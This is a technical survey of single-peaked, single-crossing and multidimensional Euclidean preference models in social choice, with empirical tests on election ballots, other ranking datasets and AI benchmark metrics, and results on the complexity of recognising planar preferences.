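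The converse is false. In 1964 Coombs published a profile with 16 voters and six alternatives that is single-peaked and single-crossing but not 1-Euclidean. *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain* (Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger, 2015) gives an example with only three voters, whose rankings are cbadef, cdbefa and edcfba. These rankings are single-peaked only on the axis a, b, c, d, e, f (or its mirror image), so the alternatives must be placed in this order and only the gaps between them can vary.

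The first voter prefers c to b, so they are to the right of the midpoint between b and c. They also prefer a to d, so they are to the left of the midpoint between a and d. Both can be true only if the gap between a and b is shorter than the gap between c and d. In the same way, the third voter's preferences for e over d and c over f require the gap between c and d to be shorter than the gap between e and f. The second voter's preferences for f over a and b over e require the gap between e and f to be shorter than the gap between a and b. No three lengths can satisfy all three conditions.

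This is the smallest possible kind of counterexample. Chen and Grottke (2018), in *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, proved that any single-peaked profile of two voters is 1-Euclidean. They also checked by computer that, with up to five alternatives, every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing is 1-Euclidean, so the models do not differ in elections of that size.

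With more alternatives, it can be hard to explain why a profile is not 1-Euclidean. If a profile has no single-peaked axis, two or three of its ballots are always enough to show this, but Chen and colleagues proved that no such limit exists for 1-Euclidean profiles. They constructed an infinite series of profiles, with 4, 6, 8 and more voters, that are not 1-Euclidean but become so if any one voter is removed. A computer can still test efficiently whether a profile is 1-Euclidean, because once the order of the alternatives is known, each voter's preference between two alternatives is a simple inequality between the voter's position and the alternatives' midpoint.

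### How many dimensions guarantee a fit

Preferences are easier to fit with a Euclidean model when it has more dimensions, and with enough dimensions every profile fits. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier asked in 2007 how many dimensions are enough. Elkind and colleagues present two answers, one based on the number of alternatives and the other on the number of voters.

With m alternatives, m − 1 dimensions are enough to allow every ranking. Three alternatives at the corners of a triangle allow all six rankings, as shown above. Four at the corners of a tetrahedron allow all 24, and the same construction works in higher dimensions.

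With n voters, n dimensions are always enough to represent every voter's ranking by distance, because each voter can have a separate dimension. Along that dimension, the alternatives are in the order of the voter's ranking, and the voter is far beyond their favourite. The voter's position on every other dimension is zero. If the voter is far enough away, differences between alternatives on the voter's own dimension outweigh those on all the others, so the alternatives' distances from the voter follow the voter's ranking.

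Bogomolnaia and Laslier also showed that the number of dimensions cannot be lowered much. They used a larger version of Condorcet's cycle, in which all voters rank the alternatives in the same circular order but each starts from a different one. With m voters and m alternatives, this profile does not fit in m − 2 dimensions. If there are at least as many voters as alternatives, the smallest number of dimensions that guarantees a fit is therefore m − 1. If there are more alternatives than voters, it is either n − 1 or n, where n is the number of voters. Elkind and colleagues listed the exact answer as an open problem in 2022.

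In an election with nine candidates and thousands of voters, any set of ballots, even a randomly generated one, thus fits eight dimensions. A Euclidean fit is informative only if the number of dimensions is small compared with both the number of alternatives and the number of voters.

### The bounding-box rule

Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti extended single-peakedness to several axes in 1993, for the case where every point of a grid is an alternative. Each alternative b defines a box with b at one corner and the voter's peak at the opposite corner. If another alternative a lies inside this box, then a is between the peak and b on every axis, and the voter must prefer a to b. If neither a nor b lies in the other's box, the voter may rank them either way.

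In the budget example, none of the three budgets lies in the box between the ideal and another. For instance, (41, 30, 29) is closer to the ideal than (43, 26, 31) on roads and parks but farther on schools. The rule therefore allows all six rankings of the three budgets, including those of voters who use l_1 distance, l_2 distance and Leontief utility.

Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, apply the rule to any set of candidates, with each axis simply an ordering of them. They give an example with five candidates and two axes:

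- The first axis is c₄, c₃, c₁, c₂, c₅.
- The second axis is c₁, c₂, c₄, c₅, c₃.

The only candidate between the same two others on both axes is c₂, which lies between c₁ and c₅. A voter whose favourite is c₁ must therefore prefer c₂ to c₅, and one whose favourite is c₅ must prefer c₂ to c₁. Each condition excludes 12 of the 24 rankings with that favourite. Voters with any other favourite can rank the remaining candidates in any order. The two axes together allow 96 of the 120 possible rankings, whereas a single axis allows 16.

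Under this rule, a profile can stop being two-dimensional single-peaked when an alternative is removed, which never happens on one axis. Elkind and colleagues give an example with six alternatives. Suppose all voters rank a first and disagree about the rest in every possible way. If a is at the same end of two axes that are otherwise the reverse of each other, no alternative lies between a and another one on both axes, so every ballot fits. If a is then removed, the remaining rankings of five alternatives do not fit any pair of axes.

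Elkind and colleagues avoid this with a stricter version of the rule. Whenever b lies between a and c on every axis, no voter may rank b below both of them, even if the voter's favourite is a fourth alternative. In the five-candidate example, no voter may rank c₂ below both c₁ and c₅. This excludes 40 rankings instead of 24, because c₂ comes last among the three in a third of the 120 possible rankings. The two versions are equivalent when there is only one axis.

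Even the stricter version excludes very little when there are few alternatives. Elkind and colleagues prove, for both versions, that d axes can accommodate every possible profile with up to 2 raised to the power 2ᵈ⁻¹ alternatives. The limit is 2 for one axis, 4 for two, 16 for three and 256 for four. For example, the axes a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c are enough for four alternatives, because no alternative lies between the same two others on both axes and the rule therefore never applies.

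The limit is exact because, with five alternatives, at least one alternative lies between the same two others on both axes, whichever two axes are chosen. The example with c₂ has only one such case, so no other pair of axes for five alternatives can exclude fewer than the 24 rankings it excludes. With three axes, the rule cannot exclude any rankings of up to 16 alternatives. A Euclidean model might need 15 dimensions to accommodate the same rankings.

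Two-dimensional Euclidean preferences can break the bounding-box rule, because the rule treats the voter's favourite alternative as the peak, and that alternative may be some way from the voter's ideal point. The rule holds if each voter's ideal point is itself one of the alternatives, since a point inside the box is then closer to the ideal point on both dimensions. Elkind and colleagues place alternatives a at (0, 0), b at (9, 1) and c at (10, 10), with a voter at (0, 9). The voter is 9 units from a, about 10 from c and about 12 from b. The favourite is a, and b lies between a and c on both dimensions, yet the voter prefers c to b. This voter's preferences would fit different axes, but Elkind and colleagues do not know whether every d-Euclidean profile fits some set of d axes.

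### The number of rankings each model allows

On a fixed axis, m alternatives have 2ᵐ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings. Each ranking can be built from last place up by repeatedly taking the alternative at either end of the remaining axis, which gives two choices for every place except first.

If the alternatives have fixed positions on a line and voters prefer nearer ones, fewer rankings are possible. The midpoints of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs divide the line into at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 intervals, each with its own ranking.

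For fixed positions on a plane, the count of regions for four alternatives extends to any number. The largest possible number of rankings is

m(3m − 10)(m − 1)(m + 1)/24 + m(m − 1) + 1.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Fixed positions on a line, at most | Fixed axis, single-peaked | Fixed positions on a plane, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 46 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 128 | 351 |
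| 12 | 479,001,600 | 67 | 2,048 | 1,992 |

With four alternatives, the plane allows three quarters of all rankings. With eight, it allows less than 1 per cent, which is still nearly three times as many as a single-peaked axis allows. With twelve, the axis allows slightly more than the plane. The gap widens from there, because each new alternative doubles the number of single-peaked rankings, while the number for the plane grows only roughly as the fourth power of the number of alternatives.

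The comparison slightly favours the single-peaked axis, because the single-peaked column fixes only the order of the alternatives, while the Euclidean columns fix their exact positions. A researcher who fits a plane to ballots can choose the positions after seeing the data, and different positions allow different sets of rankings.

### How likely a random profile is to be single-peaked

A common axis becomes less likely with each additional voter. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, calculated how likely this is under several models of random voting. In the simplest, known as impartial culture, each voter independently draws one of the m! possible rankings, all equally likely. There are m!/2 different axes, and each voter has a chance of 2ᵐ⁻¹/m! of fitting a given one. The probability that n voters share some axis is therefore at most

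(m!/2) × (2ᵐ⁻¹/m!)ⁿ.

It can be lower, because this calculation counts a profile more than once if it fits several axes.

With three candidates, the exact probability that random rankings share an axis is 38 per cent for five voters, 5 per cent for ten and about one in 200 million for fifty. With five candidates and five voters, it is below 0.26 per cent. Even two voters who rank ten candidates at random share an axis only 1.3 per cent of the time. Lackner and Lackner conclude that an exact fit in real data is very unlikely to be accidental, even in a small data set. However, an exact fit could easily be accidental with three candidates and a handful of voters.

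Random profiles often have a Condorcet winner even when they have no common axis. Lackner and Lackner compare the probabilities of each in a related model where every possible tally of the ballots is equally likely. With three candidates, as the number of voters grows, the probability of a common axis approaches zero, while the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches 15/16.

Real voters influence one another and respond to the same candidates, so their rankings are not independent. The Pólya urn model allows for this. The urn starts with one ball for each possible ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and returns it with a fixed number of extra balls of the same kind, which makes that ranking more likely for later voters. Researchers often add as many extra balls as the urn held at the start (m! for m candidates), which gives the second voter about an even chance of copying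 the first. With this setting and five candidates, the probability of a single-peaked profile is at least 43 per cent for ten voters and at least 12 per cent for fifty.

For ten candidates and fifty voters, the guaranteed minimum is 2.2 per cent, but nearly all of it comes from cases in which all fifty voters submit the same ranking. Such a profile is trivially single-peaked and is no evidence that the voters see the candidates along a line.

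The Mallows model assumes a central ranking from which voters deviate at random. The probability that a voter submits a given ranking is proportional to φ^d, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 and d is the number of pairs of candidates that the ranking orders differently from the central one. At φ = 1 the model is the same as impartial culture, and as φ approaches 0 everyone submits the central ranking. For five candidates and fifty voters, Lackner and Lackner found that the probability of a single-peaked profile is at least 49 per cent when φ is 0.05 and at least 7 per cent when φ is 0.1. When φ is 0.3, the lower bound is about three in a billion.

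Estimates of φ from real data sets range from 0.7 to almost 1. The results for the Mallows model are lower bounds on the probability that a profile is single-peaked, so a tiny bound does not prove that the probability itself is tiny. But the only values of φ for which these results show single-peakedness to be likely require voters to agree about almost everything, and the estimates suggest much less agreement.

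### How well the permitted rankings cover the rest

Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, measure how far voters who do not fit a domain would have to change their rankings to fit it. They count how many swaps of neighbouring candidates would turn each possible ranking into the nearest permitted one, and average the results. They convert the average into a score from 0, for a domain with only one ranking, to 1, for a domain with all of them. The number of permitted rankings does not show this distance, or how different the permitted rankings are from one another.

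The table below gives the results for eight candidates, where two rankings can differ by at most 28 swaps. The Euclidean rows are averages over random candidate positions.

| Domain | Permitted rankings | Average swaps needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions on a line | 29 | 8.7 | 0.38 |
| Single-peaked on a fixed axis | 128 | 8.0 | 0.43 |
| Fixed positions on a plane | 351 | 6.1 | 0.57 |
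| Fixed positions in three dimensions | 2,311 | 3.9 | 0.72 |

Moving from a single-peaked axis to a plane nearly triples the number of permitted rankings but shortens the average distance by only about two swaps. Moving to three dimensions shortens it by about two more. As the number of candidates grows, the scores of the Euclidean domains fall much faster than those of domains whose size grows exponentially, such as the single-peaked domain.

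A domain's size is a poor guide to this kind of coverage. For eight candidates, the largest set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle with an odd number of voters contains 224 rankings. It scores 0.44, about the same as the single-peaked domain, which contains only 128, partly because only four of the eight candidates come first in any ranking in the larger set. The comparison supports Puppe's argument for the single-peaked domain.

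The "caterpillar" domain is also cycle-free and has the same number of rankings as the single-peaked domain (128 for eight candidates), but it covers the possible rankings much better. One builds each of its rankings by taking the candidates in a fixed order and putting each in either the highest or the lowest place still open. The first candidate therefore comes first or last on every ballot, the next comes first or last among the rest, and so on. The domain scores 0.61, and a random ranking is only about 5.4 swaps away from it. It also covers the possible rankings better than the plane does, although it is hard to think of an election in which everyone would regard a particular candidate as either the best or the worst.

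An earlier measure gives a similar order. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a few representative rankings can stand in for a whole domain. The more swaps separate the domain's members from their nearest representatives, the more diverse the domain is. The caterpillar domain is the most diverse, followed by three dimensions and then the plane. The single-peaked domain ranks ahead of only the line with fixed positions and the single-crossing domain. Both measures treat all rankings alike, so they describe what a model can represent, not how many actual voters it would fit.

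Researchers usually simulate Euclidean elections by scattering candidates and voters at random over the same square. The 2025 study also found that elections made this way contain noticeably fewer different rankings than the plane allows. Each permitted ranking belongs to voters in one region of the plane, and some regions lie entirely outside the square or are so small that no simulated voter lands in them. Scattering the voters over a larger square reaches more regions but does not increase the number of different rankings that appear, so Faliszewski and colleagues recommend also drawing directly from the list of permitted rankings.

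## Election ballots and other rankings tested for single-peakedness

Real rankings nearly always fail exact tests of single-peakedness. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) cites two such tests. Mattei built elections with three and four candidates from film ratings in a Netflix competition, and only 0.03 per cent of them were single-peaked. Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of restricted domains in five-candidate presidential elections of the American Psychological Association.

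A single unusual ballot can rule out every axis, so large groups usually fail a test for single-peakedness even if nearly everyone in them thinks of the options as lying on a line. Researchers have therefore also measured how much a profile would have to change to become single-peaked.

### Four measures of near fit

*Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2012) compares nine measures of how close an electorate is to being single-peaked, four of which matter most for the tests below. Its example has 202 voters. A hundred rank the candidates abcde and a hundred rank them in reverse, edcba, so the only axis that fits both groups is a, b, c, d, e. The last two voters have the rankings abced and edcab, and neither ranking is single-peaked on that axis.

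| Measure | Permitted change | Least change needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Voter deletion | Remove whole ballots | 2 ballots |
| Candidate deletion | Remove the same candidates from every ballot | 2 candidates, such as a and e |
| Local candidate deletion | Remove a few candidates from each ballot, which can differ between ballots | 1 candidate per ballot |
| Additional axes | Let some voters use a different axis | 1 extra axis (b, a, c, e, d) |

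Each measure suits a different explanation of why the rankings are not single-peaked. Voter deletion makes sense if a few eccentric voters are responsible. Candidate deletion suits an election with a candidate whom voters cannot place on the axis, perhaps from a new party. Local candidate deletion allows for personal friendships and grudges, and for voters who fill in the bottom of the ballot carelessly. Additional axes suit an electorate whose members care about different issues, each of which orders the candidates differently.

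A profile can be close to single-peaked and still have a majority cycle. Condorcet's cycle becomes single-peaked if a second axis is allowed, since any two of its three rankings fit a common axis. It also becomes single-peaked if one candidate is dropped from each ballot, because a ranking of two candidates fits any axis. A small voter-deletion distance is more useful. If removing 20 voters leaves a single-peaked profile whose Condorcet winner beats every rival by more than 20 votes, that candidate is also the Condorcet winner of the full profile.

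The measures also differ in how hard they are to compute. Erdélyi and colleagues found a fast method for candidate deletion, but voter deletion is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Elkind and colleagues point out that for single-crossing profiles, voter deletion is easy and candidate deletion is hard. Finding the smallest number of additional axes is also NP-complete, although *On the Complexity of Constructive Control under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences* (2020) gives a fast test for whether two axes are enough. All of these measures are easy to compute if the axis is known in advance.

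### The best single axis in two Dublin constituencies

Sui and colleagues applied these measures to ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, in which voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. Dublin West had nine candidates and 29,989 ballots, of which 3,800 ranked every candidate. Dublin North had twelve candidates and 43,942 ballots, of which 3,662 were complete. The main tests used only the complete ballots.

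Their program finds the axis that fits the most ballots. It builds axes from the two ends inwards and counts how many ballots are still compatible with each partial axis. If that number is no higher than the score of the best complete axis found so far, the program abandons the partial axis, since adding candidates cannot raise the count. In Dublin North it scored only three of about 240 million complete axes and finished in three seconds.

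The best axis fits 109 of the 3,800 ballots in Dublin West (2.9 per cent) and 14 of the 3,662 in Dublin North (0.4 per cent). Making the ballots single-peaked by deleting voters would therefore mean removing more than 97 per cent of these voters in Dublin West and more than 99 per cent in Dublin North.

These figures are low but well above chance. On an axis fixed in advance, 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings of Dublin West's nine candidates are single-peaked, so about 3 of 3,800 random ballots would fit. For Dublin North's twelve candidates, 2,048 of 479 million rankings are single-peaked, so most likely none of 3,662 random ballots would fit. Sui and colleagues chose the axis after seeing the data, which raises the fit, but not enough to explain the results. If the ballots were random, the chance that any axis would fit more than 15 of them in Dublin West, or more than 4 in Dublin North,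 would be below 1 in 100.

Real ballots can be closer to single-peaked than random ballots even if voters didn't see the candidates along a political line, since voters can submit the same ranking for many other reasons.

The percentages are also low partly because each ballot has to pass a series of checks. When a ballot is read from last place upwards, each candidate must be at one end of the axis that remains after the lower-ranked candidates are removed. A ranking of nine candidates has to pass this check seven times, because the final two candidates always pass. A fit of 2.9 per cent corresponds to an average pass rate of about 60 per cent at each check, compared with 35 per cent for random ballots. In Dublin North there are ten checks, and the rates are 57 and 29 per cent. Many voters could therefore be following the axis to some extent, even though very few follow it for the whole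 ballot.

However, a single axis still fits the ballots poorly by the other measures. No axis fits more than 109 ballots in Dublin West, so at least 35 axes are needed to cover all 3,800. Dublin North needs at least 262. Sui and colleagues also tried a step-by-step method, which finds the best axis, removes the voters who fit it and repeats with the rest. It used 447 axes in Dublin West and 1,452 in Dublin North. The true minimum for each constituency lies between its two figures.

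Dropping candidates from individual ballots helps only moderately. When the program could drop two candidates per ballot in Dublin West, it still needed 31 axes to cover every voter. With four per ballot in Dublin North, it needed 39. Fitting every voter to one axis required dropping seven of the nine candidates in Dublin West and ten of the twelve in Dublin North, which leaves two on each ballot and would work for any profile. The program does not always find the smallest number of deletions, so these results may overstate the misfit. Even so, Sui and colleagues report that aggressive approximation raised the share of voters who fit a single axis to only 50 per cent in Dublin West and 25 per cent in Dublin North.

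### What a second axis adds

Sui and colleagues then looked for the best pair of axes under the bounding-box rule. If x lies between a voter's favourite and y on both axes, the voter must prefer x to y; the rule requires nothing else. This is a much weaker condition than allowing one additional axis, which requires each voter to fit one of the two axes completely. Under the bounding-box rule, a voter can fit the pair without fitting either axis alone.

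| Candidates dropped per ballot, at most | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.5% |

The search covered only some of the possible first axes, so the best pair may fit even more ballots. Sui and colleagues conclude that preferences in these elections are "nearly single-peaked in two dimensions".

The contrast with the single axis is striking, but much of it may come from the looseness of the rule. Consider nine candidates and these two axes:

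- The first axis is c, d, e, f, g, h, i, a, b.
- The second axis is a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i.

No candidate lies between a and any other candidate on both axes, and the same is true of b. For example, the candidates between a and e are f, g, h and i on the first axis and b, c and d on the second. Anyone whose favourite is a or b can therefore rank the other eight candidates in any order and still fit. If a and b are the two most popular candidates and half the voters put one of them first, at least half the ballots fit, however those voters rank the rest.

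Dropping candidates makes this problem worse. If a voter ranks candidate *a* third, dropping the two candidates above it from that ballot makes *a* the favourite, and the rest of the ballot then fits in any order. With two deletions allowed per ballot, every ballot with *a* or *b* in its top three fits automatically.

Even random ballots would often fit these axes, either exactly or after a few deletions. About 23 per cent of all rankings of nine candidates fit exactly, compared with 0.07 per cent for a single axis, and at least 58 per cent fit after two deletions. With twelve candidates and two axes of the same kind, about 17 per cent of rankings fit exactly and at least 57 per cent fit after three deletions. Real voters concentrate their high rankings on popular candidates, so a search that can choose the axes could fit considerably more of their ballots without finding any political structure.

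The Dublin results are higher than these figures for random ballots, but random ballots are too easy a standard. A fairer test would keep each voter's top few choices, shuffle the rest and search again for the best pair of axes. Another would choose the axes using half the ballots and check how well they fit the other half. Sui and colleagues report neither comparison. They acknowledge that the two-dimensional model predicts less than the one-dimensional one, and they call their findings preliminary until someone repeats the tests on other elections.

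The evidence comes from only two constituencies in one city, and only from voters who ranked every candidate (13 per cent in Dublin West and 8 per cent in Dublin North). These voters may know more about the candidates than others do. Some may have numbered every box out of habit without thinking much about the lower places, in which case the tests understate how well their real opinions fit an axis.

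### Short ballots and newer elections

Most voters in ranked elections leave some candidates out. *Preferences on Ranked-Choice Ballots* (2023) cites a list of 17 such elections, in which the highest average share of candidates ranked was slightly more than 80 per cent. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American elections with three candidates and no strong majority favourite, a median of 35 per cent of ballots name only one candidate.

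Whether an incomplete ballot fits an axis depends on how one treats the candidates left unranked. For example, a voter might rank only a and b, in that order, when the axis is a, c, b, d. If the test ignores c and d because the voter's opinion of them is unknown, the ballot fits. If it assumes that the voter likes c and d less than a and b, the ballot doesn't fit, because c lies between a and b on the axis but is ranked below both.

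When Sui and colleagues included incomplete ballots, the share of ballots that fitted the best axis rose to 6 per cent in Dublin West and 6.5 per cent in Dublin North. They expected a rise, since candidates a voter hasn't ranked cannot violate single-peakedness. The increase therefore doesn't show that voters with short ballots think more in terms of a line than other voters do.

Far larger collections of ballots now exist. For *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) assembled data from 325 elections in Australia, 1,128 in Scotland and 401 in the United States. Tests of these newer ballots for single-peakedness seem to be scarce, and they will require decisions about how to prepare the data. Most of the Scottish elections fill several seats, so a party often runs more than one candidate. Voters who agree about the parties may rank two candidates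 from the same party differently for local reasons, so an axis that fits the parties may not fit the candidates. For some of their analyses, McCune and Wilson kept only the strongest candidate of each Scottish party.

They also reduced each election to three candidates by running the usual eliminations until three remained, since only 185 of the elections had exactly three. That suited their question, but it would make a test for single-peakedness very lenient. A complete ballot fits a three-candidate axis unless it puts the middle candidate last. One of the three candidates must come last on no more than a third of the complete ballots, so an axis with that candidate in the middle fits at least two thirds of them. If 35 per cent of voters name only one candidate and their ballots count as fitting, the minimum rises to 78 per cent of all ballots.

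In the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives, some ballots ranked too few candidates to be tested for single-peakedness. McCune and colleagues place the three candidates from left to right as Mary Peltola, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Palin urged her supporters to vote for her alone, and 36 per cent did. Their ballots do not show whether they preferred Begich to Peltola, as single-peakedness on this axis requires.

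Election results provide only weak, indirect evidence of single-peakedness. McCune and Wilson prove that if voters rank all three candidates and their preferences are single-peaked, instant-runoff voting (the single-winner form of the single transferable vote) cannot elect the candidate with the most last places. The middle candidate has no last places, so one of the two outer candidates must have at least half of them. With more than half, that candidate would lose to each of the others head to head and could not win the final round. McCune and Wilson found that instant-runoff voting seldom elects such candidates in real elections. But it would do so only about 7 per cent of the time in a large electorate where everyone ranked three candidates at random, so these results can be rare even when voters share no axis.

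### Sports results, music charts and city rankings

Datasets in which people rank many alternatives are hard to find. Boehmer and Schaar note that PrefLib, the main public database of election data, had only 165 elections with ten or more candidates and not too many ties. They therefore collected thousands of rankings from other sources and treated them as ballots. In one dataset, each "voter" is a stage of a Tour de France, and its ballot lists the riders by their times. In another, each "voter" is a country, and its ballot lists songs by how often people there played them on Spotify on a given day. Other datasets rank cities, countries and universities by statistical indicators.

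Boehmer and Schaar created 500 profiles from each of 12 datasets, each profile with 15 candidates and 30 ballots. For each profile, they chose a source election at random and sampled candidates and ballots from it. Of the 6,000 profiles, 79 (1.3 per cent) are single-peaked. All but two of these come from weekly rankings of Ultimate Fighting Championship fighters, which Boehmer and Schaar label as boxing.

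The fighters' rankings change little from one week to the next. In an average profile from this dataset, all 30 ballots agree on 89 per cent of the pairs of fighters. Many ballots are also duplicates, because Boehmer and Schaar sampled them with replacement from source elections that averaged only about 17 rankings. Such profiles can be single-peaked simply because their ballots disagree so little. Boehmer and Schaar describe the profiles that fit a restricted domain as typically "quite degenerate".

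Few of the other profiles are close to single-peaked. Removing at most 4 of the 15 candidates is enough to make about 15 per cent of them single-peaked, and removing at most 10 is enough for 56 per cent. Removing 13 would work for any profile, since only two candidates would remain. Removing voters instead gives similar results. A quarter of the profiles need at most 18 of the 30 ballots removed, and half need at most 23.

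Boehmer and Schaar observe that their profiles are closer to single-peaked than the Dublin ones, possibly because they have fewer voters. Small profiles do have an advantage on this measure. One ballot always fits some axis, so making a profile of 30 ballots single-peaked never requires removing more than 29 of them, or 97 per cent, which is roughly the share that had to be removed for Dublin West.

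The distance also depends heavily on which rankings make up a profile. When the voters are the days of one month in a single country, half the Spotify profiles can be made single-peaked by removing five or fewer songs. When the voters are different countries on a single day, making any of the profiles single-peaked requires removing at least 9 of the 15 songs or at least 21 of the 30 ballots. Tastes in one country barely change from day to day, whereas listeners in different countries prefer different songs.

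These results suggest that nearly single-peaked profiles are uncommon in this kind of data, which is useful to computer scientists who design algorithms for such profiles. The results are much weaker evidence about political preferences, because some of the rankings do not record opinions. Some rank cyclists by their times on a mountain stage. Others rank cities by indicators of pollution and health care, and there is no reason to expect those rankings to fit a common line.

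Many of the profiles do satisfy a weaker condition called value restriction. It requires every group of three candidates to include one whom no voter ranks first among the three, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. With an odd number of voters, this prevents majority cycles.

### AI benchmarks with metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to evaluations of AI systems. Developers often compare language models on several metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and then want one overall ranking. If each metric is a voter and each model is an alternative, majority voting can produce a cycle. On one set of logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three metrics.

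Gordienko and colleagues used the results of 22 language models, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Four of their six metrics are slightly different measures of accuracy, and the other two are running time and output length. The researchers formed 3,486 combinations of three to nine models and three to six metrics. In 1,426 of these (41 per cent), the metrics' rankings of the models are single-peaked in every subject, though the axis can differ between subjects.

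This is a much higher rate than in the other datasets, but the profiles are much smaller. Three random rankings of three models are single-peaked on a common axis 78 per cent of the time. Gordienko and colleagues therefore compared their results with random rankings for the same numbers of models and metrics. The table shows the share of single-peaked profiles when there are three metrics, counting each subject separately.

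| Models | Benchmark results | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% |

The benchmark rankings are single-peaked far more often than chance would predict, especially with more models. Most of the excess comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. When all three metrics are versions of accuracy, 99.98 per cent of profiles are single-peaked, for much the same reason as with the fighters' rankings. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the share is 82 per cent. When the metrics represent different goals (one accuracy metric, running time and output length), a common axis is no more likely than by chance, and the share is 40 per cent, against 46 per cent for random rankings.

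Models often have tied scores, and the main analysis puts tied models in alphabetical order, which makes the metrics agree more than they otherwise would. When Gordienko and colleagues broke ties at random instead, the share of combinations that were single-peaked in all 57 subjects fell from 41 to 30 per cent.

Two other benchmark collections, which compare older machine-learning methods, fit single-peakedness less well. The first ranks six methods by accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and 7 of its 63 datasets are single-peaked. The second ranks seven methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of its 80 datasets is single-peaked, but majority voting still produces a complete ranking without cycles in 40 of them.

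## Rankings tested for a fit to points on a plane

Very few of the Dublin ballots fit a single axis. Many fit two axes, but under a rule that excludes little. The two-dimensional Euclidean model is much stricter. A profile is planar, or 2-Euclidean, if the candidates and voters can be placed on a plane so that every voter ranks nearer candidates higher. Once nine candidates have fixed positions, at most 583 of the 362,880 possible rankings, or 0.16 per cent, can occur. Testing whether a profile is planar is much harder than finding an axis.

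### Why a plane is harder to test than a line

On a line, once the order of the candidates is known, a voter's preference between two candidates shows only which side of their midpoint the voter is on. These conditions are linear, meaning they add unknown positions but never multiply them, so computers can solve large systems of them quickly. The algorithm that Elkind and colleagues outline therefore first orders the voters so that the profile is single-crossing, then looks for a single-peaked axis compatible with this order, and then solves for the positions.

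On a plane, no order of the candidates simplifies the conditions in this way. Each condition contains products of a voter's coordinates and a candidate's coordinates, both unknown. If the candidates' positions were known, placing each voter separately would be easy, so the hard part is finding those positions.

Peters (2017), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, proved that testing whether rankings fit points in a space is NP-hard for any fixed number of dimensions from two up. It is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is therefore probably harder than any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

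The proof turns a problem about straight lines into one about rankings. The line problem is to decide whether lines can be drawn so that each of several given combinations of sides, such as "above line 1, below line 2, above line 3", occurs somewhere on the plane. Peters creates two candidates, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each line i, and one voter for each combination. All voters rank the first pair above the second, the second above the third, and so on. Within pair i, a voter prefers aᵢ if their combination includes "above line i", and bᵢ if it includes "below line i".

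If this profile is planar, the perpendicular bisectors of the candidate pairs are the required lines. Conversely, if the lines exist, one can place the voters close together in the middle and the two candidates in each pair far away on opposite sides of that pair's line, with every pair farther out than the one before. A fast test for planar preferences would therefore quickly determine whether such lines exist, a problem that other researchers had already shown to be this hard.

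All the rankings in this construction are single-peaked. With three pairs, they fit the axis a₃, a₂, a₁, b₁, b₂, b₃. A profile can therefore fit an axis but not a plane, because an axis fixes only the order of the candidates, while a fit to the plane requires distances that match every voter's comparisons.

Peters also showed that for some planar profiles, every valid placement needs coordinates whose number of digits grows exponentially with the number of voters and candidates. Therefore, no algorithm that outputs a placement can always be fast, and this conclusion does not depend on any unproved assumption.

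Two forbidden patterns are enough to identify the profiles that don't fit a single axis. Peters proved that no finite list of forbidden patterns characterises the profiles that fit a given number of dimensions, from two upwards. An infinite list could still be useful if a computer could quickly recognise the patterns on it. But Peters showed that no such list exists unless every problem in this class has easily checked proofs of its "no" answers, which would be surprising.

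The l_1 and l_∞ distances seem to be easier. Guessing the order of all the voters and candidates along each dimension makes the conditions for l_1 linear, and l_∞ also requires guessing which dimension has the largest difference. Both problems are therefore in NP. Whether they are NP-hard is apparently still open, according to the catalogue *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

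A planar fit is also less useful for computation than an axis. Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* that the Kemeny rule remains NP-hard on planar profiles, and they know of no direct computational advantage from fits in two or more dimensions.

### Searching for a proof either way

These results describe worst cases, and a method that may answer "unknown" can still settle most real profiles. In a first attempt, Peters gave profiles from PrefLib to a general solver for polynomial inequalities, which could not settle any of the non-trivial ones within an hour. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2023), in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, had much more success with a method designed for the plane.

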